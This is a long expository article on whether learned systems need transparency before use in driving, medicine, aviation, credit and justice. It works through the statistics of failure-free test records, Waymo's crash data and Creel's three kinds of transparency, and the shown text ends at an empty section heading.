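# Transparency and trust for machine learning systems in critical domains

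## Critical domains, learned systems and the argument for transparency

In machine learning, an algorithm fits software's behaviour to examples, instead of a programmer writing the rules. Hospitals, carmakers, lenders and courts use or test such software for decisions that can seriously harm people if they are wrong. Many engineers and lawmakers think nobody should rely on it for these decisions until it is transparent, which means, roughly, that the people who use it, check it or live with its decisions can find out what they need to know about it. Others think a good enough track record is sufficient. The dispute is about how much evidence people need before relying on a system that could harm them, and whether any of that evidence must come from examining how the system works internally.

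### Where failure does grave harm

A critical domain is a field of use, such as driving, where a system's failure can cause grave harm to life, health, liberty, livelihood or essential services. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, as WNYC reported in *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The investigators nonetheless attributed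 the crash primarily to the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone. Uber had blocked the software from emergency braking and relied on her to brake instead.

Cases from medicine are often less clear. In 2021 the device maker Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. A Reuters investigation, which Tuoi Tre News carried as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared the reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after the change. In about three years on the market without AI, the device was the subject of seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were hurt, according to those reports. The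 reports are unconfirmed, the counts would also rise if more surgeons used the device, and its current owner denies any link between the AI and the injuries. FDA reports often lack detail, and redactions protect trade secrets. The public record doesn't show what part the algorithm played in the TruDi cases, whereas in Tempe the car's own records let investigators reconstruct the last six seconds. Much of the practical appeal of transparency is that it makes this kind of reconstruction possible.

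Aviation has the strongest safety record of these fields. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, gives the 2022 fatality risk on commercial jets as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Engineers reached that level with methods that assume they can state in advance what each part must do, and learned components fit those methods badly.

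The harms from AI in credit and criminal justice are lost loans and pretrial detention rather than crashes, but lawmakers have grouped these uses with physical ones. *Annex III* of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes credit scoring and assessing a person's risk of reoffending alongside safety components for road traffic and the water supply. US federal agencies work under a similar rule, the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025). It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, civil rights, health, safety, or access to credit and employment. The memo presumes that tools for bail, sentencing and parole are high-impact, and a use can qualify whether or not a human oversees the decision.

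A National Academies committee uses a narrower term, safety-critical system, for an engineered system whose failure can cause physical harm to people, property or the environment. This definition excludes bail and credit scores. The committee also set aside purely digital systems such as chatbots, while granting that these can do harm. The narrower term has a practical advantage, because physical failures tend to be visible and countable. A wrong bail decision may never come to light, because someone held in jail has no chance to show that they would have turned up for trial. Evidence about failures is therefore harder to gather in some critical domains than in others, and an argument that works for aircraft may not apply to courts.

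### What training produces

Neural networks are the most common kind of learned model today. To build one that spots pedestrians in camera images, developers collect images and label each one correctly. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its first layer multiplies the pixel values by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a fixed curve and sends the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a score for each label. Before training, the weights are typically random, so the scores are useless.

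Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which measures the model's errors on the examples. Write f(x; w) for the network's output on image x with weights w, and y for the correct label. With n examples, a typical loss is

L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

where ℓ is the penalty for a single error. The algorithm calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and shifts that weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this a great many times. In a modern network the process sets millions or billions of numbers, and no person chooses the final value of any of them.

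When the trained network processes an image, its middle layers turn the pixels into new sets of numbers. These numbers are the learned representation, the model's internal encoding of its input, which is found by training rather than written by a person. The representation changes with each image, although the network's weights stay the same. Developers can train a network on one task, such as filling in a deleted part of a picture, and reuse the representation for another, such as classifying X-rays. Engineers can tell that a network extracts useful features from an image, but they have great difficulty determining exactly what each feature covers. The National Academies committee concluded that engineers doing safety work therefore cannot find a large network's gaps and errors by inspecting its internals.

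Engineers build a conventional part from a written specification, and testers check the part against it. For a learned component, as the same committee put it, the specification is the set of training examples. A written rule such as "stop for any person on the roadway" applies to a woman wheeling a bicycle across a dark road, even if its author never imagined that case. Training examples specify the right answer only for the inputs they contain. On other inputs, the model's behaviour depends on what it happened to learn in training, and even zero loss on the training data guarantees nothing about its behaviour on new images.

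Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann (2008), in *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*, illustrated the problem with a support vector machine, an older kind of learned classifier, trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. It performed acceptably on the data, but in a corner of the plane that held no data, its prediction switched from one class to the other for no reason. In two dimensions, anyone can see this on a plot. A camera image has a dimension for every pixel value, and each image lies far from every other, so it is hard even to define which inputs the training data cover. Traditional learning methods also fail when conditions change after a system is put into use.

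### How the demand arose

People wanted understandable systems long before today's neural networks. Luke Muehlhauser collected several early warnings in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which he wrote in 2013 while directing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote in 1977 that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" so that people could keep control of them. Blay Whitby wrote in 1996 that people can test a neural network on many cases and know that it works, but typically never know exactly how.

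*Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains*, Nusser's doctoral thesis at Magdeburg (2009), treated this worry as an engineering requirement. One of its applications was airbag control, where a wrong decision to fire cannot be reversed. Nusser wrote that experts in such fields distrust learned models because they often cannot interpret and validate what the models have learned. He thought high accuracy on the available data did not resolve this, because nobody could prove that a "black box" (a system whose inputs and outputs one can see, but not its workings) would perform well on every possible combination of inputs. Testing alone could not provide that proof for any system with more than a handful of possible inputs.

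His remedy, developed with colleagues at Siemens, was to split a problem among small submodels that each use only two or three of the inputs, so that an engineer can plot each one and look for odd behaviour. The developers name a preferred class that no submodel may misclassify in the training data, and each new submodel works on the cases that earlier ones missed. In Nusser and colleagues' test on an artificial problem with 150 cases of one class and 100 of the other, the first submodel left 53 errors and a second reduced these to four, all outside the preferred class. When they made the other class the preferred one, submodels using two of the original inputs could not solve the problem, so they had to build an extra input with a small neural network. Even so, a version of the method went into automotive safety electronics.

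Muehlhauser described what he called a common view, without claiming it was a consensus. In this view, black-box testing can give some confidence in a system, but people can run further checks on a system they can inspect, such as formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets a written specification. Many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. Systems built from hand-written logical statements are usually easier to inspect, but far fewer people use them. He concluded that society could put disproportionate effort into developing transparent methods and making opaque ones more transparent. He noted that a logical system of 200 rules may be easier to follow than a statistical one of the same size, but he did not know whether that holds at 100,000 rules, or how much of a system's transparency comes from the interface people use to inspect it.

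In 2008 Nusser and colleagues wrote that complex models "are not applied" to safety-related uses, but that is no longer true. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, far outperformed earlier methods at recognising objects in images, and deep learning has since spread to medical imaging, self-driving vehicles and avionics. By early 2026 the FDA had authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI, twice as many as by the end of 2022. Models have also grown. The National Academies committee judged that the scale of the largest models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to many tasks, had so far made explanation and traceability virtually impossible.

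Researchers have, however, made some progress in using proof to check learned systems. One version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, runs on small neural networks. Researchers have used automated provers to check these networks against written rules, such as which advice is acceptable when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The National Academies committee acknowledged this kind of progress and called for more work on scaling up the methods.

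Lawmakers have also taken up the subject, though slowly. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026 the Council of the EU announced a delay in *Artificial Intelligence*, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The amendments were in force by the end of July, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

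### The argument in five steps

The argument for transparency has four premises. Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a system when its failure could harm them, and it is warranted when evidence shows that the system will do the task.

1. Where failure does grave harm, people may rely on a system only if their trust in it is warranted, and the warrant must grow with the harm.
2. Tests and track record alone cannot supply that much warrant.
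3. Only openness about how the system was made, how it is run and how it works can supply the rest.
4. Learned representations keep the inner workings closed.
5. So systems that depend on them are not yet fit for critical use, however well they score.

Some engineers already act on something close to the conclusion, since certain safety standards explicitly forbid some uses of machine learning. Anyone who disagrees with the conclusion has to reject at least one of the argument's premises.

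Few people reject the demand for warranted trust outright (premise 1), but they disagree about how much is enough. Safety engineers speak of tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given setting. This level varies, and the Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would. Withholding a system can also cause harm. Under the same US memo, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Critics who stress this harm would set the standard by comparing the system with the available alternative, which is often a fallible human.

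Defenders of opaque systems, particularly in medicine, dispute premise 2. If careful trials show that a tool gets better results, they see no reason to wait for an explanation of how it does so. US policy is partly consistent with this view. Agencies must test high-impact AI before they use it, but an agency without access to the code, model or data may test the system by querying it and observing its outputs. Critics reply that tests provide the least evidence about rare events and changed conditions, where critical systems tend to fail. They add that some safety-critical parts are allowed to fail only about once in a billion times, a level of reliability far beyond what ordinary test scores can show.

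Safety engineers largely agree that a model's test scores are not enough to justify trusting it, but they deny that the remaining justification must come from transparency (premise 3). They argue that it can come from safeguards around the model. Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can catch an obstacle that the camera network misses, and a model that reliably reports its own uncertainty can trigger a fallback when that uncertainty is high. Neither safeguard requires anyone to interpret the network. In Tempe, the backup was one distracted person. But the National Academies committee, which makes this case at length, also wants developers to disclose models, training data and test methods, and engineers can hardly choose the right backup without knowing how the model fails. It is also unclear what could serve as a comparable safeguard for a bail score.

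Two groups dispute the claim that learned systems are closed (premise 4). Some follow Nusser and build models that a person can read from the start, and many of them deny that this has to reduce accuracy much. Others accept large networks and try to decipher their representations or explain single outputs after the fact. If either group succeeded, the argument would still hold, but only for the models that remained closed.

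There is also a gap between premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 requires openness about how a system was made, how it is run and how it works, but premise 4 rules out only openness about how it works. A company could publish the training data, test results and incident logs of a network whose workings nobody can understand. The conclusion therefore follows only if such records cannot provide the missing warrant by themselves. How much they can provide varies by case. In Tempe they mattered a good deal, because the NTSB traced the death to an inattentive operator and a company with an inadequate safety culture, and reading the network's weights would have revealed neither.

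## Trust and how much evidence it needs

The first two premises of the argument for transparency are that grave risks call for strong evidence and that testing cannot supply enough of it. Both are partly claims about quantity, so basic statistics can do much to settle them. Some of the disagreement, though, comes from people using the word "trust" to mean different things.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

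*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review article that much later research builds on, describes trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which is trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do, whether or not they trust it. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the car drive or signing the prescription that the software proposes. Trust usually leads to reliance, but each can occur without the other. A defendant who distrusts the risk score that a judge consults cannot opt out of it, and someone who trusts driverless taxis may still prefer the bus.

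Alon Jacovi and colleagues, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), added that it makes little sense to trust a system in general. People trust it to keep a particular contract, a stated promise about what it will do and under which conditions. For a driverless taxi, the contract might be to carry passengers around central Phoenix without injuring anyone, which wouldn't cover driving in snow. In their account, trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a passenger trusts a safe car because it looks expensive, that trust is unwarranted. They say warranted trust can come from seeing that a system reasons in an acceptable way or from observing how well it performs. The dispute over testing is about how much trust observed performance can warrant on its own.

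People can easily trust a system more than it deserves. Partial driving automation, such as Ford's BlueCruise, needs the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that many drivers trust these systems too much, and that the monotony of supervising them wears down attention. A bored driver can stop watching the road without deciding that the car is safe, so relying too much on a system does not always come from trusting it too much. Either excessive trust or boredom could explain why the operator in Tempe was looking at her phone.

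People can also distrust a system that has earned trust. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, an association of US state road-safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive reported that he wanted people to judge the cars on data from millions of miles, not on a single viral video. If those data are sound, someone who turns down a driverless taxi because of a video may end up riding with a more dangerous human driver.

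It is often too early to tell whether people trust a system too much or too little. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter setting out their concerns, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, and the office thought it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions. Even if the board members were wrong about the system, it was reasonable for them to withhold their trust, because the evidence to justify it did not yet exist.

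### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has handled n cases without a failure, and that every case had the same unknown probability p of going wrong, independently of the others. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The values that remain satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, which rearranges to

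p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation is good once n is above 30 or so. The result is an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The true rate could be far lower, but the record is not enough to establish that. Supporting a limit ten times lower requires a run without failures that is ten times as long.

In autumn 2026, Utah began another pilot, which lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes on its own for 500 patients, while a physician reviews its decisions afterwards each day. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. Even if all 500 prescriptions in the second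 stage are correct, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the error rate, so the state could not rule out that 60 of the next 10,000 prescriptions would be wrong.

Those 500 cases may well be enough evidence for mild acne. The pilot excludes severe acne and oral medicines, and the software can only choose among treatments that people have approved in advance, so a wrong choice should do limited harm. The same 500 cases would be a very poor basis for letting software set chemotherapy doses. This supports the idea that the evidence must grow with the possible harm. Utah's approach also shows an alternative to collecting a great deal of evidence, which is to keep the possible harm small.

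A perfect record is unlikely. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, reviewers would disagree with about 20 of the 500 prescriptions. Some of those disagreements might not be errors, since clinicians also disagree with each other. In early data that Utah presented on the Doctronic pilot, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. For another of its pilots, the Utah Department of Commerce lists thresholds of over 98% agreement on 250 requests and then over 99% on 1,000. A system that passed the second test with nine disagreements could still have a true disagreement rate of about 1.6%.

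Deaths on the road are much rarer than bad prescriptions, so showing that driverless cars are safe takes far more evidence. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) to show that they are no deadlier than this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

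In aviation, engineers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion hours of flight, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the same formula, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for a single unit running day and night. With 10,000 units it would still take 34 years, and nobody could change the design in the meantime. Safety researchers call such requirements "ultra-high reliability" and have long accepted that failure-free testing alone cannot confirm them in any feasible time (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). Aircraft engineers have always had to make up for this limit on testing by analysing the design, which is harder with learned components.

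### When the bound holds

The calculation depends on conditions that learned systems often violate, most importantly that the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues apply their constant-rate model to a "finalised" version of a car in an unchanging environment, and they treat thoroughly retraining a component, or moving the car to another country, as changing the failure rate. Retraining can alter many of a network's weights at once. An update that fixes one error may therefore introduce another, and engineers cannot read the weights to confirm that everything else still works.

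How much of the old record still counts depends on how similar the new version is to the old one, which is hard to measure. If none of it counts, the driverless-taxi company Waymo, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles again, without changing the software during that time. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial remedy. An assessor states what they know about how the old and new failure rates are related, for example that the car has moved to a less demanding environment. The old record can then support a claim about the new situation, but only as far as the assessor can justify that relationship.

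A more frequent event can be measured instead, such as the number of times per mile that a human test driver takes over from the software. An earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), fitted models to 51 months of Waymo's takeover data and found that they could help in planning tests, but warned against reading the trend as a measure of safety. As the software improves, test drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers can fall partly because drivers miss the moments when they should step in. A company that wants a better number can also work on reducing takeovers instead of reducing danger.

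A second condition is that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in its operational domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, said in a webinar that developers often gather training data as a side effect of ordinary business (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). If they gather test data the same way, the tests will have the same gaps as the training data. None of the cities in Waymo's published comparison gets appreciable snowfall, so the hundreds of millions of miles driven there provide very little evidence about driving in snow.

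The cases must also be independent. Five hundred patients with nearly identical skin and symptoms test the prescribing software far less thoroughly than 500 varied ones. Similarly, every car in a fleet may run the same model and share its flaws. Ten thousand such cars are rather like one driver in ten thousand places, and unusual weather can expose the same weakness in many of them on the same day.

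Finally, someone has to notice the failures. If the physicians in the Nolla pilot catch only half of the system's errors, 500 cases with no observed errors limit the true error rate to about 1.2%, not 0.6%. If they catch a tenth, the limit is about 6%. If failures never come to light, as can happen with wrong bail decisions, no number of cases is enough. Counting how often ordinary patients come to harm also wouldn't reveal what an attacker could do. In the Doctronic pilot, outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, although Utah's AI office judged that the system's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

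### Ninety-seven per cent and one in a billion

The best image classifier cited by the National Academies committee gets 97.0% of its answers right on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The committee compared this with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers commonly expect of a system. Taken literally, the classifier's error rate is 30 million times too high. The committee concluded that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap by themselves.

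But the 97% is a rate per image, while 10⁻⁹ in aviation is a rate per hour of operation (the committee's summary gives no unit). To convert one into the other, an engineer needs to know how many images the system processes in an hour and how often a wrong label leads to harm. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, of which the classifier would get more than 1,000 wrong. Nearly all of these mistakes could be harmless. Confusing two breeds of dog rarely affects how a car should drive, and a pedestrian whom the software misses in one picture will appear in the next a tenth of a second later. The 97%, a 2019 figure, also counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses, so its first guess is wrong more often than that figure implies.

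Repeated looks help only if the errors are not all alike. The software in Tempe had more than five seconds to identify Elaine Herzberg correctly and never did. So the comparison doesn't measure how far a self-driving car is from being safe, and it could overstate or understate the gap. The underlying problem, as Dietterich described it, is that machine learning researchers have generally concentrated on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. A high average can hide a small group of inputs on which the model is nearly always wrong.

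Engineers can still build a system that is more reliable than any of its parts. Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a lidar sensor does too. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person only once in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, the combined rate is about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes having several kinds of sensor as indispensable and says that cameras alone are not enough. But extra sensors don't help with a fault in later processing, such as the one in Tempe, where the software detected Herzberg but could not predict her path.

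Redundancy also makes very strict targets look easier to test. Suppose a system fails in a given hour only if two separate channels both fail in that hour. To reach 10⁻⁹, each channel can have a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 100 units of each could demonstrate that in some 40 days of failure-free running. But this assumes the channels are independent, and confirming independence at this level by testing would again take billions of hours. Engineers have to argue for it from the design, for example by showing that the channels use different physics, training data and software. They need to know a good deal about how the system was built, even if they never interpret a network's internals.

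Another approach is to have the model report how uncertain it is about each input. Suppose a classifier makes 300 errors in 10,000 images. If it hands over the 1,000 images it is least sure of, and these include 297 of the errors, only three remain among the other 9,000. A car can slow down and take more pictures when the model's uncertainty is high. This approach works only if there is a safe fallback and the model's uncertainty predicts its errors well. The second condition is hardest to meet for new kinds of input, where it matters most. The National Academies committee noted that methods for detecting novelty assume that the training data vary in all the important ways, and that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use.

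### Adding other evidence to the record

The 3/n bound uses only the test results, but engineers usually know more. They may have proved that a simple emergency-stop system works, or run the car through millions of simulated miles. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and few assessors can justify so much detail. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion may depend heavily on parts of the prior that the assessor chose with little evidence.

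Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed in 2019, the assessor states a goal ε for the death rate per mile and a probability θ that the car already meets it before road testing begins, together with a floor below which no car could go. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that is least favourable to the car. For a record without deaths, this prior places probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the assessor can then be at least this confident that the true rate is no higher than p:

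C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundred times safer than human drivers and asked how many miles of test driving it would take to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human. The answer depends heavily on how sure the assessor is at the outset that the car meets the goal. An assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no test driving, and one who is 90% sure needs 69 million miles. At 50%, the figure is about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's 275 million, and at 10% it is 476 million.

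That belief therefore needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved to be free of dangerous faults. Nuclear engineers may have such a history, but driverless cars are new, so a confident prior is harder to defend. The assessor also cannot use this prior to justify a failure rate lower than the original goal, however long the car drives, because the prior does not distinguish a car that just meets the goal from one that far exceeds it. Even so, in this example, good evidence about the car's design and safety systems could replace roughly 200 million miles of driving.

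Releasing a product involves many risks, and no single formula covers them all. Engineers in many safety-critical fields therefore write an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo calls its version a safety case, whose overall goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The company breaks down the possible hazards, sets an acceptance standard for each and assesses the evidence before release. After release, it uses its crash record to check whether this process led to the right decision.

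Writing the argument down lets other people challenge individual steps. An assurance case for Uber's test car would have needed a step stating that the person behind the wheel would notice a hazard and brake in time. A reviewer could then have asked for evidence that people stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. After a model is retrained, engineers can also work out which steps depended on the old version and test those again, instead of restarting the count of test miles from zero. However, the company writing the case usually wants to release the product, and outsiders can find a bad step only if the company lets them see it.

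### The driverless-car record

Driverless taxis now provide the largest public test of these ideas. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with an average human driver covering the same distance in the same areas, the company reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The last figure implies about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the true average over that distance is probably no more than about eight, less than a seventh of the human figure.

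Waymo made these comparisons itself, although it publishes the data and bases its methods on peer-reviewed papers. It adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day, and leaves out freeways. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars may have a smaller advantage over a sober, attentive driver. The comparisons also combine many versions of the software and hardware. Splitting the miles among them would leave too few to assess each one, and Waymo relies on its safety case to judge new releases.

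IIHS published an independent check in July 2026. Its researchers reviewed reports of crashes involving several companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Their crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Their overall injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure for a later and much longer record.

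Crash counts include collisions that the driverless car did not cause. *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did, while the rate at which other vehicles ran into them was only 40% lower. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in Understanding AI, examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

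Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its total in June was just short of RAND's threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a record without deaths, and it is based on a national average that includes roads and conditions the cars rarely meet. The steep fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, but it does not rule out a rare fault that kills people without first causing many lesser injuries.

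Moving to a new city raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no crash causing serious or fatal injury. Typical human drivers would average 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so they would also have none about 30% of the time. The 94% drop in crashes that set off an airbag is stronger evidence, because those crashes happen often enough to compare rates.

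The table applies the 3/n bound to several standards. The driving times assume 4 million miles a week with no failures and no changes to the software.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free evidence needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.6% of acne prescriptions are wrong | 500 reviewed cases | One stage of the Utah pilot |
| Serious crashes are no more frequent than for human drivers (0.21 per million miles) | 14 million miles | Under 4 weeks |
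| Deaths are no more frequent than for human drivers (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles | About 16 months |
| Deaths are 100 times rarer than for human drivers | 27.5 billion miles | About 130 years |
| At most one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years for one unit |

Testing can therefore show whether a large driverless fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, and Waymo's fleet does in the cities the company has studied. Testing may soon also be able to show whether such a fleet causes fewer deaths. It cannot establish the reliability that aviation demands, and it provides little evidence about a new model on its first day. The claim that tests and track record are not enough is correct only for these stricter standards.

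The right standard depends partly on the alternative to deploying the system. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But being somewhat better than a person is not a good reason to adopt an aircraft component if it would replace something already extremely reliable.

Verifying even a good record requires some openness. US rules require companies to report crashes of automated cars, but not how many miles the cars have driven. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage but its competitors do not, so the IIHS researchers could count the competitors' crashes but not calculate their crash rates.

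## What transparency and opacity mean

People use "transparency" for many kinds of openness, and a system can have one kind while lacking another. For example, Waymo publishes mileage figures, but they don't show how its software recognises a cyclist. Here transparency means that a stated audience has access to what it needs to know about a system and about the activities that produce and run it. Opacity is the lack of transparency. Both come in degrees, and it makes little sense to call a system transparent without saying who needs to know about it and why.

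### Algorithm, code and run

Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, register 600 million collisions a second, and software has to discard all but about 100 of them. When physicists considered giving this job to neural networks, some colleagues were alarmed because nobody would be able to reconstruct why the software had discarded a particular collision. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2019) addressed such complaints in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, which distinguishes three forms of transparency.

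Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. The Tempe investigators got a good deal of this last kind of knowledge from the car's records.

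A person can understand a program's algorithm, its code or a particular run without understanding the other two. Two programmers can write the same algorithm in very different code, so knowing the algorithm doesn't reveal how a given program works. Over the years, climate modellers add local fixes that make the software run but have no basis in theory, so someone can read each fix and still be unable to say what algorithm the whole model now follows. Even if the algorithm and code are correct, a particular run can still go wrong. For example, cosmic rays sometimes corrupt the data of telescopes carried by balloons, and nobody could discover that by studying the code.

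Structural transparency also requires more than being able to read the code. Creel describes two standard software packages that contained coding errors. Cosmologists relied on both packages and did not notice the errors until a team ran the same model in each and compared the results.

### One chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The network is small by current standards, with eight million weights and three billion multiplications per image. Its developer publishes the code and all the weights.

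Anyone with the right skills and a computer can now follow an image through the network, layer by layer, and reproduce the result. This is structural transparency, at least in a limited sense. Creel accepts that a person who can trace every artificial neuron's response knows, in one sense, how the code carries out the algorithm. But she also defines structural transparency as understanding how the code brings about the result. The trace for a single X-ray contains three billion multiplications, which would take a person about 95 years to check at one per second without stopping, and it provides little understanding.

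Publication provides much less functional transparency. Creel points out that a learned system involves two algorithms. The first, written by the developer, adjusts the weights during training, and anyone can study it if the training code is public. The second is the procedure the trained network uses to turn an X-ray into a probability, which nobody wrote. The weights specify this procedure completely, but nobody can restate it as rules that a radiologist could assess, such as how much a cloudy patch at the base of a lung should count. So nobody can say why one image scored 0.9 and a similar one 0.4. Outsiders with the weights can at least experiment, for instance by blanking out parts of an image to see whether the score changes.

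Run transparency requires records that the developer cannot publish in advance. The hospital's software may shrink each image or alter its contrast before the network receives it, and an update may change these steps. A clerk may attach the wrong patient's file. To investigate a missed case of pneumonia, the hospital would need the image as the network received it, the software version in use and a log of what the clinician saw.

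Creel also counts knowledge of the training data as run transparency. In one of her examples, Google researchers generated pictures of what an image classifier had learned to recognise as a dumbbell, and the pictures included arms. The researchers suspected that the training images never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. The X-ray network could have a similar flaw. If most of its training images of pneumonia came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds, it might have learned to recognise the machine. Someone reading the network's weights would probably never notice this, but a simple table showing where the images came from would raise the suspicion at once.

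### Where opacity comes from

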